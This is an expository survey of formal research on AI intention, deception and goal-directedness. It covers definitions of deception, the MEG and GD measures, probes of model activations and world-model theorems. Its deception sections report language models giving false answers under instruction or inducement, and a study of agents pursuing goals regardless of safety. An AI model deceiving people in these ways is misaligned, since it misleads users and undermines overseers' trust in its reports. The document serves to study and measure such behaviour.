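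The test seems to fail in one case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named C-4, just as the driver didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, but the added sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. In that case, the test's literal result could be right.

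The same difficulty arises in other conversations, because an experimenter can fix an outcome only by adding words, and those words carry other information. In a grid world, the experimenter can fix an outcome without telling the agent anything else. These demonstrations were also single exchanges, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would behave the same way.

### The test on more models

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned the test into multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They used GPT-4 to write scenarios, such as a user with a headache, along with possible replies and a sentence that makes each reply's outcome certain. A model scores a point for helpful intent if it chooses a helpful reply, such as suggesting a painkiller, and switches to another helpful reply when told the user has already taken one.

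They tested GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models. The smallest models had the lowest scores for helpful and harmless intent, and models fine-tuned for conversation generally scored higher. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and the largest Llama and Mistral models had nearly perfect scores. These results measure reasoning as well as intention, since a model that can't follow the added sentence can't adapt to it. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4 was answering questions it had written.

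Another set of questions tested whether models intend unethical means. In one, the user wants a better job and the only suitable one belongs to their superior. A model intends the unethical means if it suggests spreading rumours about the superior in this case, but suggests a harmless approach when other jobs are available. No model did this consistently. Pre-trained Llama models and Claude models scored around 0.25, which is what random choice would give. GPT-3.5 had the highest score.

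A Llama chat model with 13 billion parameters had the lowest score for unethical intent. It typically chose the unethical option in both cases, so by the definition it didn't intend the result. A system that spreads rumours whether or not they help can do more damage than one that spreads them only for a purpose. A low score is therefore not evidence of good behaviour unless one also counts the unethical choices.

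### Deception

Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Everitt had already used intention to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, presented at NeurIPS 2023. Under their definition, an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. The working group says the paper also provides graphical criteria, and describes its experiments on reinforcement learning agents and language models as illustrations.

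Suppose a weather forecaster also sells umbrellas. He knows that tomorrow will be dry, but a listener will buy an umbrella if she expects rain. The sale is worth 10 to him, and a wrong forecast loses him 1 in reputation. Forecasting rain yields 9 and an honest forecast yields 0. If the listener were going to expect rain anyway, an honest forecast would yield 10 and he would have no reason to forecast rain, so he intends her to expect rain. Her belief is false and he doesn't share it, so he deceives her.

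If his barometer were broken and he expected rain himself, he would be making a mistake. Now suppose his barometer works and he sells no umbrellas, but dramatic forecasts attract an audience worth 3 to him. Forecasting rain then yields 2, and an honest forecast would yield 0 even if the listener expected rain anyway. Her false belief is a side effect, so he doesn't deceive her under this definition, although he knowingly tells her something false, which many people would call a lie.

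Deception requires an intention, so the criterion for intention implies that a speaker can deceive only if there is a directed path from the speaker's decision through the listener's belief to the speaker's utility. The umbrella seller has such a path, unlike the forecaster who wants an audience. A designer can also remove the incentive to deceive with a path-specific objective, which scores the agent as if its action had not changed the listener's belief. The umbrella seller would then be scored as if the listener still expected a dry day. He would lose 1 unit of utility by forecasting rain, so he would tell the truth.

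Applying the definition to a language model also requires determining what the model believes. In their 2024 study of character traits, Ward and colleagues treated a model's consistent answers to direct questions as its beliefs. They checked whether models that accepted "birds have wings" and "a blackbird is a bird" also accepted that blackbirds have wings. Claude Instant 1.2 was the most accurate and the most coherent, and larger models did only somewhat better than smaller ones.

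But the answers can depend on the preceding conversation. When the researchers filled the context with false answers, GPT-4 became less consistently truthful and copied the falsehoods more often as the context grew longer. The other models didn't, and the researchers suggest that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. A more capable model may therefore be harder to question about its beliefs, because it is better at matching its answers to the context.

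### Deception research since 2024

Newer studies cover more recent models, and many avoid the question of intention. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, as a signal that causes the receiver to form a belief that differs from the signaller's own and to act in the signaller's favour. The survey presents this as a complement to definitions based on intention, because researchers can test for it without assuming that the system has mental states. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) examines ordinary prompts that give a model no reason to lie. It asks each question in a direct and a reversed form, to cancel out any preference for a particular answer, and looks for models that answer correctly in one context and falsely in another.

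*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) also gives direct evidence on whether models believe what they say. It compares how likely a model rates an answer to be true with how firmly it would defend the answer, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When three models gave deceptive answers after being told to state falsehoods, their average belief was between 0.05 and 0.12, but their commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. These answers meet the condition that the speaker doesn't believe the claim. On DeceptionBench, a benchmark that doesn't ask for falsehoods, the gap for the model GLM was only 0.03 to 0.05, because it still rated many of the flagged answers as fairly likely to be true. Under the group's definition, some of these answers may have been mistakes rather than deception.

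The main objection to the group's approach is that it infers intentions and beliefs from behaviour, which may not determine either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate. Nobody knows what drives a language model, if anything does, so both its goals and its beliefs are uncertain. In a conversation, a model also does little besides talk. When someone says one thing and does another, their actions reveal what they believe, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, it isn't clear which statement reflects its beliefs.

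In their paper on intention, Ward and colleagues concede that almost any adaptive system will count as having intentions under the behavioural test, and that it is unclear to what extent language models use a causal model nearly optimally. They answer that attributing intentions is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent, and that GPT-4 adapts well enough across many tasks for the theorem to hold approximately. In the study of character traits, they claim only that words like "intends" can describe consistent patterns of behaviour without implying anything about a model's inner states.

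The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to predict what a model will do in similar situations. It isn't enough to find a hidden goal, which would show up mainly in untested situations. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A model may repeat a common misconception because its training made that text likely, and this can harm a reader as much as a lie would. To show that the model deceives, one has to show that it chose the answer because the answer misleads. The group's definition of intention was meant to answer a similar question.

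AI agents that carry out tasks make such a test easier, because observers can compare what the agents report with what they did. *DecepEval* (2026) does this with 1,532 test cases from 28 professional scenarios, each in a neutral version and one with an added inducement, such as pressure or a reward. Inducements increased deception in nine leading models, including some that rarely deceived in the neutral version. Finding out which outcome an agent intended would also require a version in which that outcome was certain without deception.

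## Can goal-directedness be measured?

The group's tests for agency and intention give yes-or-no answers, but agency seems to come in degrees. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a scale from a thermostat through a chess engine to a person who chooses and revises their own goals, and says mathematicians still lack a definition of what increases along it.

Members of the group have proposed two ways to measure goal-directedness. In 2024, MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt measured how well a goal predicts what a system does. In 2025, Everitt and a mostly different team measured how fully a language model uses its abilities on a task. The two measures can give very different results for the same system.

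### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's criterion, usefulness for prediction. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, because an agent can be good or bad at pursuing it. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches it. This choice assumes nothing about the agent beyond its level of success. For a single decision, all these policies have the form

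π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / (sum of exp(β × E[U | d′, s]) over all options d′),

where s is what the agent observes and β measures how rational it is. With β = 0 the agent chooses at random. As β grows it favours better options more strongly, and with a negative β it favours worse ones. The score of a system with policy π is then

MEG = the maximum over β of E_π[log π_β(D | s) − log(1/n)],

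where n is the number of options and the logarithms are natural. If there are several decisions, one adds up the terms for each.

Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model policy goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). It fits best when this probability is 0.8, so β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

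| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the evidence grows by a factor of about 1.2 in a typical round, and by a factor of about 47 over 20 rounds. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each, so a score of 5 could be high in one environment and low in another.

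As the last row of the table shows, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give worse-than-random policies a negative score, but they keep the simpler version.

Fitting β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always reaches the cheese would have an average log-probability of −0.13. Doubling all utilities would raise this to −0.018, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed although its behaviour was the same. A system also scores zero for any utility it can't affect. This includes the constant utility that Jørgensen and colleagues warn about, which predicts behaviour no better than random choice does.

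Unlike the adaptation test of 2022, MEG needs no mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues show that the older algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example if the modeller includes these variables and no agent if the modeller leaves them out, although the two models are essentially the same. But MEG can't tell adaptation from luck, as the older test could. The rock that happens to fit a pipe gets the maximum score if the modeller treats its size as a decision and only that size stops the water, because the goal of stopping the water then predicts the size perfectly.

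MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in a first move that leads them to different parts of the environment. They suggest also computing MEG under interventions, which would bring back part of the older test, but leave this to future work.

### When nobody knows the goal

A researcher may suspect that a recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is then the highest score that any utility function in a given class achieves. The class can include every utility function that depends on chosen target variables, such as the users' later preferences.

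The targets must not include the system's own actions. Any deterministic policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does, so it would always get the maximum score. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about intermediate steps. If the mouse's moves affect whether it gets the cheese only through its final position, its goal-directedness score for the position is at least as high as its score for the cheese. This is because each position can be given a utility equal to the expected utility of what follows from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under this utility function as under the original, so any prediction based on the cheese can also be made from the position. Similarly, an agent that pursues something next week must look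 at least as goal-directed about tomorrow, as long as the variables for tomorrow capture everything through which it can affect next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal before the final outcome.

To compute the score in an environment with many steps, the algorithm starts with a guess for β and works backwards from the last step to find the model policy. At each step, the value of the next state is

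(1/β) × log(sum of exp(β × Q) over the available actions),

where Q is the value of each action. This is a softened version of taking the highest Q. The algorithm then compares the expected utility of the real policy with that of the model policy. It raises β if the real policy does better, lowers β if it does worse, and repeats until they match. The fit has a single peak in β, so this procedure finds the best value.

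If the goal is unknown, a neural network replaces the utility function, and each round also adjusts the network. The search can then stop at a poor solution, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score. Both versions require running policies in the environment, so neither can measure a system from recordings alone.

### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff between them. Wind pushes it one square towards the cliff 30% of the time. The goal gives a reward of 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1.

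In one experiment, the policy was optimal except that it sometimes took a random action. In another, the policy was fully optimal and the goal covered one to four squares. The table shows the score for the real reward function and the highest score that a small neural network found.

| Policy | MEG for the real reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
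| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Scores fell as the policy became more random. The score for the real reward also mostly fell as the goal became easier to reach, because many policies do well on an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The score for an unknown utility stayed high regardless of the goal's size. With one goal square, the network's score was lower than the real reward's, though a perfect search over a flexible enough class would have at least matched it. This shows that, in practice, the algorithm gives only a lower bound.

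The drop to 2.4 after adding 10% random actions is surprisingly steep. This is probably because the model policy makes costly mistakes less often than harmless ones, whereas random actions are as likely to go towards the cliff as in any other direction. MEG may therefore underrate a system that pursues a goal competently but makes different kinds of mistakes from those the model predicts.

These experiments ran on a laptop. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be infeasible in large environments.

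### Does a language model use the abilities it has?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, start from a different definition. They take goal-directedness to be a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The score compares what the model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

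GD = (actual reward − random reward) / (reward at full ability − random reward),

where each term is an average. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means that the model does no better than chance. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. A random pair averages 16 cm and the best pair is 18 cm. If the model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17.8 cm, but its towers average only 17 cm, its score is (17 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or about 0.56.

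The researchers estimate a model's full ability by splitting each task into parts and testing the model on each part separately. The tasks take place in a text-based world of three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. Every measurement has a random error of about 10%, and the model is told that it can measure again.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
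| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Say how to split blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing one |
| Plan and execute | Split the blocks and build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | The same, without knowing the heights | All five |

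In the two tasks that involve building a plan, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and a distracting Wikipedia passage appears 20% of the time.

For information gathering, the researchers add errors from the model's own height estimates to the true heights, pick the two blocks that then look tallest, and record their true height. The average over 10,000 such simulations is the reward expected if the model used its full ability.

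The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all of them, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also tried reasoning models but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies.

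Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores. They seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on information gathering and the combined task, but the gap was too small to be certain. Most of the others clearly fell short on at least some tasks, mainly because they didn't measure enough. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

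GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built given arrangements almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on that task but scored close to 1 because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. Conversation length didn't explain the shortfalls.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar in two further tests, one counting how many measurements a model took and the other checking whether it rebuilt a fallen tower. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model rather than of the task, though all the tests involved blocks.

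The researchers also changed the instructions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, especially with five blocks, while telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered its performance. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability allowed.

The score depends on whether the small tests show what a model can do. If a model also cuts corners there, the researchers underestimate its abilities and its score comes out too high. Poor planning could lower the score instead. Everitt and colleagues found from the transcripts that the models nearly always had the right approach, but three of the four tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. A model may also have other goals from its training, such as keeping answers short, and pursuing these would count as a lack of goal-directedness.

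### Where the two measures disagree

Everitt and colleagues criticise earlier measures, including MEG, for not separating goal-directedness from ability. This distinction matters in an example with four mice, each of which scores 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.

| Mouse | Reaches the cheese | MEG | Use of ability (GD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect nose, always follows it | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
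| Perfect nose, follows it 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Nose right 60% of the time, always follows it | 60% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Perfect nose, always goes the other way | 0% | 0.69 | −1 |

The mouse with the poor sense of smell does its best, but its behaviour is almost random given only the cheese's location. The mouse that avoids the cheese is perfectly predictable and gets the lowest possible score for using its ability.

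However, the criticism of MEG depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. If the diagram shows the smell as what the mouse observes, the mouse with the poor nose always makes the best choice given the smell, and its MEG rises from 0.02 to 0.69. MEG mixes up ability and goal-directedness only when the diagram omits the source of the weakness. Nobody knows how to draw all such sources for a language model, so there is good reason to measure its ability separately.

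GD is useful for finding out whether a model is holding back. It requires a stated goal, so it can't detect one that nobody gave the model. MEG with an unknown utility function could in principle detect such a goal, but only in environments small enough for MEG to be computed.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published either score for the leading models of 2026. Some newer studies use "goal-directedness" in other ways. *Just Do It!?* (2025) measures how often agents that operate a computer pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible or safe. The average across models was 80.8%. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, at 63.3% and 65.5%, while GPT-5 was among the models at 84.4% or above. Two small models rarely completed the harmful tasks, according to the study because they lacked the ability.

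A high rate in this study is bad, while a low GD score means that a model isn't making full use of its capabilities to achieve its goal. Everitt and colleagues recognised this tension, noting that many ethical principles require only partial goal-directedness. For example, it's good to make money, but not by fraud.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had models play the board game Risk under time pressure and examined 946 of their saved plans. The final goal was mentioned in 58.5% of Gemini's plans, compared with 3.1% of Claude's, 1.4% of Kimi's and 0.4% of GPT-5.1's. Gemini mentioned it more often as it came closer to winning. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the goal and 4.1 on other turns. But most of the turns that mentioned the goal were probably Gemini's, so the difference may only show that Gemini played better.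 A model can also pursue a goal without restating it every turn.

### Looking inside the model

An agent that goes the wrong way may lack a goal, or it may have a goal but mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. Behaviour alone is often not enough to tell which. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two cases by also examining a model's internal activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a full view of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

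The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time in grids of 7 by 7 squares and 78.7% in grids of 15 by 15. They were always optimal in grids without walls, but only 66.6% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

However, a useless key distracted the model. When there was no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt didn't always override this association.

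Arghal and colleagues then trained small neural networks, known as probes, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. The resulting maps were right for about 70% of squares. They were vague about walls but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to these maps. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on these maps, though the figure ranged from 37.4% to 88.4% across types of grid. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

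The 57.9% figure is hard to interpret on its own. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also matched the real grid better than they matched the decoded maps in almost every condition, so the maps probably capture the model's information about the grid imperfectly.

The probes could also predict the model's next move, with 41.5% accuracy before the model reasoned about the problem and 66.5% afterwards (chance is 25%). The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. This suggests that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the grid towards representing the next move.

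A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at the grid squares in the prompt or just before the answer. Changing one layer at the positions the probes had read had no effect. They leave the causal link between the decoded maps and the model's behaviour as an open problem, so this part of their evidence is correlational.

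### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. In one of their technical examples, a mouse in a grid without cheese does as well by wandering at random as it could by seeking cheese. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse moving at random looks like one that wants to fall in. MEG is zero in both cases because every policy has the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But a score of zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of goal-directedness, which seems the right answer.

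Their objection about how precisely to state a goal is much stronger. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, food in general, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. For any description of a goal, one can add a condition that the observed behaviour also satisfies. In the cliff experiments, for example, when the goal was four squares wide, the optimal policy scored 18.9 for goal-directedness towards the real reward and 35.4 towards a utility function that the neural network had found. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one the researchers had used to choose the policy.

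Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that choose at the same time. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the graph has a loop. Game theorists' methods for such cases need exponentially growing computing time. Treating the other mouse as part of the environment avoids this, but it leaves out how each mouse would react if the other changed its strategy.

They doubt that looking inside a system helps either, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from the weights which task each had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, since sorting data points into two classes is very different from pursuing a goal. Arghal and colleagues read activations rather than weights, and looked for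 the model's representation of the grid instead of a label for its goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a researcher's model fits a system. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, but they don't reject the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that they are explicit in the formal measures. Each score is relative to a utility function, or a class of them, that the researcher names. Two researchers who agree on the goal, the variables and the environment will get the same score, so the result isn't a matter of taste. But *The Veto Variable* grants that a high score shows only that maximising some utility function approximates the behaviour well, not that this function is the agent's own. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar concession when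 they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and say that a low score doesn't prove that there is no goal.

The reply works for questions about how strongly a behaviour points towards a given goal, but it doesn't help a safety researcher who wants to know which goal a system really has. As Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world, so one can't infer both from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

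## What must a capable agent know about its world?

A researcher who knows an agent's goal can infer a good deal about its beliefs from competent behaviour. In 2024 and 2025, Jon Richens, Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved theorems showing that an agent that does well enough in enough different situations must have a world model, meaning information from which one can predict the effects of actions. These theorems are the group's most widely noticed work, and the paper containing the first of them received an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

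Researchers had long disagreed about whether agents need models of their world. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often cite as proof that any good controller has a model of what it controls. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it proves only that some best controller responds to each state in a fixed way, which is also true of a controller that does the same thing in every state. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no inner model, because the world is its own best model. Later AI systems seemed to support him, since they could do many tasks even though nobody had built a model into them.

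### Harm and the need for a causal model

Richens had already argued that agents also need causal models to avoid doing harm. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), he, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson count an action as harmful to the extent that the person would have been better off under some default action.

Suppose an old drug and a new one each cure half of all patients. If both cure the same people, switching to the new drug harms nobody. If each cures exactly the people the other fails, switching harms the half of patients whom the old drug would have cured. Average outcomes are the same in both cases, so a system that uses only averages can't distinguish them. "Counterfactual Harm" argues that such systems will choose harmful policies after some changes in conditions.

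The measure depends on the default. In one of the paper's examples, Alice could give Bob her golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would be better off with the clubs, yet it seems more natural to say that Alice failed to benefit him than that she harmed him. The measure matches this judgment if keeping the clubs is the default.

Critics doubted that definitions like this one were practical, because causal models of real settings are hard to learn. Richens and Everitt answered that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned such a model.

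### Regret and distribution shift

An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy. In the umbrella example, a person who always takes the umbrella instead of following the forecast has a regret of 7. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent learned and those in which it acts.

Richens and Everitt represent a shift as an intervention. It may fix a variable at some value or transform the value the variable would have had, for example by moving every object two steps to the left. The transformation can't depend on other variables, because the tester would then need to know in advance which variable causes which. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift has happened but gets no practice in the new conditions. A doctor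 is in this position after moving to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment.

The theorem covers an agent that makes one decision and has no regret under any mixture of such interventions. In almost every environment, the agent's policies then determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes how much another fluctuates but never its average.

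The theorem also assumes that the decision doesn't influence the rest of the environment, and that no single policy is best under all conditions. The umbrella example meets both assumptions, since carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather and the best choice depends on how likely rain is.

### Recovering the umbrella owner's model

Suppose a tester knows how much comfort the umbrella owner gets in each case but knows nothing about the weather or the forecaster. Taking the umbrella adds 70 units of comfort in rain and subtracts 20 in dry weather, so the owner should take it whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20/90, or 2/9.

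The tester first hides the forecast from the owner. The tester will leave the weather to nature with probability q and otherwise force it to be dry. If r is the natural chance of rain, the overall chance is q × r. The tester raises q from zero, and the owner starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.741. At that point q × r = 2/9, so r = (2/9)/0.741 = 0.3.

To learn about the forecaster, the tester again lets the owner hear the forecast and looks only at days when the forecast is rain. With probability q, it rains and the forecaster works as usual. Otherwise, the day is dry and someone forces a forecast of rain. If a is the chance that the forecaster predicts rain on a wet day, the owner should take the umbrella when 70 × q × a exceeds 20 × (1 − q). A third test swaps the wet and dry days.

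| With probability q | Otherwise | Owner's choice changes at | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural weather, no forecast heard | Dry, no forecast heard | q = 0.741 | It rains 30% of the time |
| Rain, forecaster works as usual | Dry, forced forecast of rain | q = 0.263 | 80% of wet days get a forecast of rain |
| Dry, forecaster works as usual | Rain, forced forecast of rain | q = 0.946 | 20% of dry days get a forecast of rain |

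The last two results differ, so the weather influences the forecast. To check the opposite direction, the tester can repeat the first test while someone forces the forecast. The owner's choice still changes at 0.741, so the forecast doesn't influence the weather. The tester has now recovered the whole model from the owner's choices about the umbrella.

The general proof works the same way. It starts with the variables that affect utility directly and moves backwards along the arrows, using the rules already recovered to isolate one unknown probability at a time. Variables like the forecast, which matter only because the agent observes them, need a separate step.

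### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent is perfect, so Richens and Everitt proved a second version of the result for agents whose regret stays below some limit. If the umbrella owner's regret can be as high as 2, the choice in the first test may switch at any q between 0.667 and 0.815, and the tester's estimate of the chance of rain lies between 0.27 and 0.33. With a regret of up to 1, the estimate lies between 0.29 and 0.32. For small regrets, the errors grow in proportion to the regret. The tester may also miss weak arrows, because an effect smaller than the error looks like no effect.

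Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. For example, the variables could be diseases that a doctor can treat but not observe, and the decision could be whether to give pain relief. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both options were within its permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the options, the method still identified which variable caused the other about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They generated the agent's choices from the correct answers, so the experiment tests the method but doesn't show what a trained system learns.

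They also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find a good policy under any shift and for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. An agent that has learned to pursue one goal under many conditions therefore has enough information to pursue any other goal in the same environment. This could help explain why training on a narrow objective sometimes produces broad abilities. The result doesn't show that training will produce a causal model, since the training data may not contain enough information to learn one.

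### Many goals in a single environment

The 2024 theorem excludes agents whose actions change the world, such as robots. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers these agents but requires a different kind of competence, the ability to achieve many different goals in one environment. The paper is also known as *General agents need world models*.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. Its depth is the number of steps. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed if it either repairs a machine or finds an engineer.

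The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be the estimate that a tester can extract from the agent's policy. The theorem states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, the table shows the largest possible error when P = 0.25.

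| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 201 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals 2,001 steps deep must therefore know this probability as precisely as a perfect agent on goals 201 steps deep. The bound is weaker for rare events, because an estimate can satisfy it and still be off by many times the true probability. An imperfect agent may therefore know nothing about such events.

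The tester extracts the estimate by offering the agent two bets. Suppose a robot stands on the mouse's icy floor, where a step to the right goes wrong 25% of the time. The robot must try this step from the middle square 100 times. It first steps right to bet that at most k tries will go wrong, or left to bet that more than k will. The tester needs to see only this first move.

When k is small, a good agent bets on more than k failures. As k increases, a perfect agent switches its bet at k = 25, because 25 or fewer failures are likelier than more than 25. The procedure subtracts one half from 25 and divides by the 100 attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.245. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere from k = 23 to k = 27, so the estimate would be between 0.225 and 0.265. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment. The method requires the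 agent to perform well only on these bets, not on every possible goal.

The argument requires an agent that pursues goals over more than one step. Richens and colleagues also proved that one can't learn anything about these probabilities from an agent that cares only about the next state, even if it is perfect. Such an agent only has to know which action is best. Whatever the value of a given probability, all actions could have the same effects, and then any choice would be optimal. The agent's choices are therefore compatible with every possible value of that probability.

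### The extraction experiment

The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Richens and colleagues trained 10 agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. They then applied a simplified version of the procedure, which had access only to the agents' policies.

| Steps of experience | Average error at depth 10 | Average error at depth 50 | Average error at depth 600 |
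|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

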